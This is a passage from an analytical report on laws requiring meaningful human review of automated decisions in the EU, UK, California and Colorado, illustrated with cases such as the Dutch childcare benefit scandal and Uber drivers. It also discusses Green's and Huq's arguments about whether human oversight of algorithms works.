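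Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and welfare, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without relying on the old exceptions, though tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about an automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply only if the original decision was made without "meaningful human involvement".

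The ICO's test of meaningful involvement predates the new articles. Under its 2020 guidance, which Green quotes, a decision is not exempt from the rules just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. Reviewers must weigh all the relevant information and have the competence and authority to disagree with the system. In their guidance, the ICO and its European counterparts also treat very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated, which is reasonable, though such agreement doesn't prove it.

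### California and Colorado

California's SB 947 covers dismissal and discipline but not hiring. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) notes that the governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

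The reviewer may confirm a decision using the same data the system used. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for lateness, and a manager checks the delivery times and finds them correct. The dismissal may still be discriminatory if the company sends its immigrant drivers to the most congested districts. The manager would have to compare drivers on similar routes to notice this, and the law allows that comparison but does not require it.

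An employer can also argue that it did not rely "primarily" on a system's output because the output was only one factor among several. The law makes that argument harder to win, because once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can also award damages and legal costs.

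California's privacy rules similarly apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and one that only appears to meet it can also avoid offering them unless somebody investigates.

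Colorado's law applies whenever a system "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits, so adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system outside it. The definition of "meaningful human review" in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is also unusually specific. The reviewer must

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
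- consider the primary evidence that is available and relevant
- have training in how to conduct the review
- know the system's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors
- not "default to the system output".

This definition would address several of the weaknesses researchers have found, if organisations followed it. But people can ask for a review only after an unfavourable decision, and the organisation has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so people cannot sue under the new law if the organisation refuses. For 2026–27 the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

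Colorado's law also does much less than the 2024 AI law it replaced to prevent discrimination before a system is used. The 2024 law never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new version drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Developers must disclose a system's known limitations, but a developer that has never compared error rates between groups may have no known disparity to disclose. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these systems.

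The details were still changing in the autumn. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an August draft that would require an independent reviewer where feasible and forbid using automated decision systems in the review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The interim draft from October kept the January date, but the attorney general's office said that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a description unlikely to fit a hurried review by a well-meaning employee.

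### How a review becomes nominal

A review can meet the wording of a law and still change almost nothing. One reason is lack of time. Suppose an agency gives a reviewer 120 files in an eight-hour day, and each file takes 15 minutes to read properly. The reviewer can read 32 files and has to approve the other 88 unread. Even if they catch 70% of the unfair recommendations in the files they read, they would catch only about 19% overall.

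Poland had a system of this kind for unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Software sorted them into three profiles using their interview answers and data such as age, sex and disability. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third qualified for very little. Staff at job centres could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff had little time, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some assumed that the computer was objective.

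These reasons suggest that staff often left profiles unchanged without judging whether they were right. The people profiled could do little about it because the government did not tell them how the software scored their answers. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling were partly unconstitutional, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

Management rules can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI system even when they have enough time. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Such a rule may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier and safer for the reviewer.

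#### A score without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and having a non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they were given no information about why a score was high. They therefore could not tell when nationality had raised a score, or correct for it.

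The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Explanations alone would probably not have prevented the harm, because the authority also applied very strict repayment rules. The Dutch data protection regulator found that officials had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, so the model was not the only source of discrimination.

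#### Review as a reason to keep a biased system

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. These advances are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In February 2024 the department's own fairness analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model selected for investigation. The *Guardian*, which obtained the analysis, reported disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for bias by race or sex.

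The department had earlier said that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision on payment. That decision comes too late to prevent some harm, because someone the model wrongly selects may wait longer for money they urgently need, even if the official approves the payment. Officials who review claims one at a time also cannot see the disparities that the fairness analysis found, but the department treated their review as a reason to continue.

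#### A court looks at what reviewers did

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether human review at Uber was genuine. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because specialist staff had taken part in each decision. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Staff had made the decisions remotely, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard. In a related case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court held that drivers were entitled to information about automated processes such as fraud-probability scores.

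The Uber ruling shows that a company can't avoid Article 22 just by naming a reviewer. But the drivers had to go to court to establish what the review involved, and in 2021 a lower court had accepted Uber's account of it. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group. Most people who lose a job or are refused a loan have neither the money nor the evidence for such a case.

### Who asks for a review

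Several of these laws offer a human review only to people who ask for one. This costs much less than reviewing every decision, and a person who complains can supply facts that the system lacked. Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know they can ask, or lack the means to do so, and the remedy can be slow.

Review on request can also widen a disparity, even if reviewers are completely fair. In the job example, the system wrongly rejected 16% of qualified applicants from group A and 42% of those from group B. Suppose 30% of those wrongly rejected from A ask for a review but only 5% of those from B do, perhaps because fewer of them know they can or are able to read the notice. Suppose also that reviewers correct the mistake in 80% of the cases they receive from each group.

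| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 160 | 420 |
| Wrongly rejected and asked for a review | 48 | 21 |
| Accepted after review | 38 | 17 |
| Still wrongly rejected | 122 | 403 |

Review corrects 24% of the mistakes about A and 4% of the mistakes about B, so the gap grows from 26 percentage points to 28. An employer that checked only the appeals would see nothing wrong, because both groups won their appeals at the same rate.

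Appeals would leave this gap unchanged if wrongly rejected people from B asked for a review about 38% as often as those from A (160/420), and would narrow it if people from B asked more often than that. Better notices could therefore help, and Colorado requires notices that people with disabilities or limited English can use. An employer could also review a random sample of rejections, which would reach people who never ask.

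Even a successful appeal may come too late. In Colorado, an employer has 30 days to explain an unfavourable decision, and the August draft rules allowed 45 days for a review. An applicant who requested a review on the day the explanation arrived could wait 75 days in total, and the employer may have filled the job by then. The draft required organisations to suspend the decision during the review where possible. That would protect someone about to lose a benefit, but it is harder to apply to a vacancy.

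### Green's case against oversight rules

Green sorted the 41 policies in the survey by what they require of people. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines that word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and avoid relying on it too much.

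Green argues that these conditions are either already common or very hard to meet. Judges, for example, can already override risk scores, but they often do so in ways that harm defendants. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias can persist despite training and explicit instructions to check. The task is also awkward because agencies usually adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to find its mistakes.

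More importantly, Green argues that rules requiring human review may lead officials to approve a system they would otherwise reject, because they believe a reviewer will catch its mistakes. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court had doubts about COMPAS, the score used to predict reoffending, but allowed judges to consider it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

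Green finds this reasoning contradictory. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it must not change any, judges have no reason to see it. If the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate or fair, it should have required a better tool or kept the score out of sentencing.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the human reviewer. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to sell or use such a system in a largely Black city.

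#### Proof before use

Green proposes a two-stage process in which a government agency would have to justify a system in public before using it for decisions with serious consequences. Green does not propose removing reviewers and letting algorithms decide alone.

1. The agency writes a report. It has to show that the use does not violate basic rights, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the task, and that the decision does not need more individual judgement than an algorithm can provide. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test whether they can oversee it and whether it improves their decisions. Tests would start with lay people and then move to the professionals who will use the system.
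2. The public or an elected body reviews the report. The agency may not use the system without approval, and it has to keep monitoring how staff use it afterwards.

By default, people would keep making decisions that require a lot of discretion, and an algorithm could assist them only if research showed a benefit. An algorithm could decide mostly or entirely by itself if it was trustworthy and the decision followed clear rules. Green warns that too much human involvement might make these rule-based decisions worse.

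Amsterdam's Smart Check is a partial test of this approach, because the city made the project depend on the results of a pilot. A law that required only a reviewer would have allowed the project to continue, since the city had planned to have a person check every flag. The committee of benefit recipients opposed the project but had no power to stop it. An elected council could have stopped it, although councillors who answer to a majority may also approve a system that harms a minority.

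Proof in advance also has limits. Reviewers behave very differently from one setting to another, and a pilot may be too small to reveal harm to a minority. Approval would therefore have to be provisional, and monitoring matters as much as the first report.

Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is probably too general. Reviewers in Allegheny County and at Jobindex produced less unequal results than the systems alone would have. But Green's proposal does not depend on review always failing. If review works in some places and not in others, an agency has good reason to test its own reviewers before relying on them.

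### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision at all, and considers four possible grounds for one:

- people might be more accurate across the whole population
- individuals have an interest in taking part in a decision and giving their reasons
- a machine might fail to treat someone as an individual or to give reasons of its own
- automation might have wider harmful effects, for example on the distribution of power in society.

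Huq concludes that none of the arguments he considers supports a general right to a human decision. The difference between human and algorithmic decisions is also less clear than it looks, since people design every algorithm. Huq therefore sees the real dispute as being about when people get involved rather than whether they do.

Preferring human decisions can also lead to worse results. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city replaced it with human judgement, which found far fewer defective pipes for the same number of attempts.

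Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Huq argues that governments should not use a machine where a decision involves a moral judgement or where nothing measurable represents the outcome they care about. For instance, a machine should not evaluate employees if no measure tracks how well they do their jobs. Where a machine is suitable, its decisions would have to comply with due process, privacy and equality. Like Green's proposal, Huq's applies to the state rather than private companies.

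In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning. A score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. This alone would not prevent discrimination. As the invented example about reoffending showed, a program's flags can be equally reliable in two groups even though it wrongly flags far more people in one. A score can also be perfectly calibrated for a poor target, such as the hospital system's medical costs. Huq's broader version could cover both cases, but judges would then have to decide which disparities matter and whether the target is good.

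### The case for keeping a person in the process

Defenders of human review can reply that even an accurate system leaves out some of what matters about a person. Suppose a lender's score gives each of 100 recent immigrants a 60% chance of repaying, and 60 of them would repay, so the score is well calibrated. If the lender requires at least 70%, it rejects all 100, including the 60 good borrowers, and none of them can point to a mistake in the data or the formula. A loan officer who asks for foreign bank records may be able to tell many of the good borrowers from the rest.

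Huq could answer that the lender should add foreign records to the model. That would be better for everyone whose records the model can read, but engineers cannot anticipate every relevant fact. Green accepts that algorithms adapt badly to unusual circumstances and that some decisions need individual judgement. The main dispute is whether reviewers will exercise that judgement well. They are more likely to do so if they have time to gather new evidence than if they only look again at the inputs to the score.

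People may also need someone who will listen to them. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one employee made the effort to investigate. This is a strong argument for giving people a way to contest decisions, but a weaker one for having a person make every initial decision.

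A right to a calibrated system would be hard for someone like Taylor to use alone. She could show that her own record was wrong, but to show that the system was badly calibrated she would need many other people's scores and outcomes, which few applicants could get. A right to human review gives an individual something to ask for immediately, while regulators or groups of claimants are better placed to enforce standards for the whole system.

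Accountability is the other main argument for human review. Unlike a program, a person can explain a decision and face consequences for a bad one. Detroit shows how easily this turns into blaming the most junior person involved, but the law can assign responsibility to others. In a discrimination case under Colorado's existing laws, courts will divide fault between the developer and the organisation that used the system. The new act also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, and complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. An employer in Colorado cannot escape liability for a discriminatory decision by showing that a reviewer signed it.
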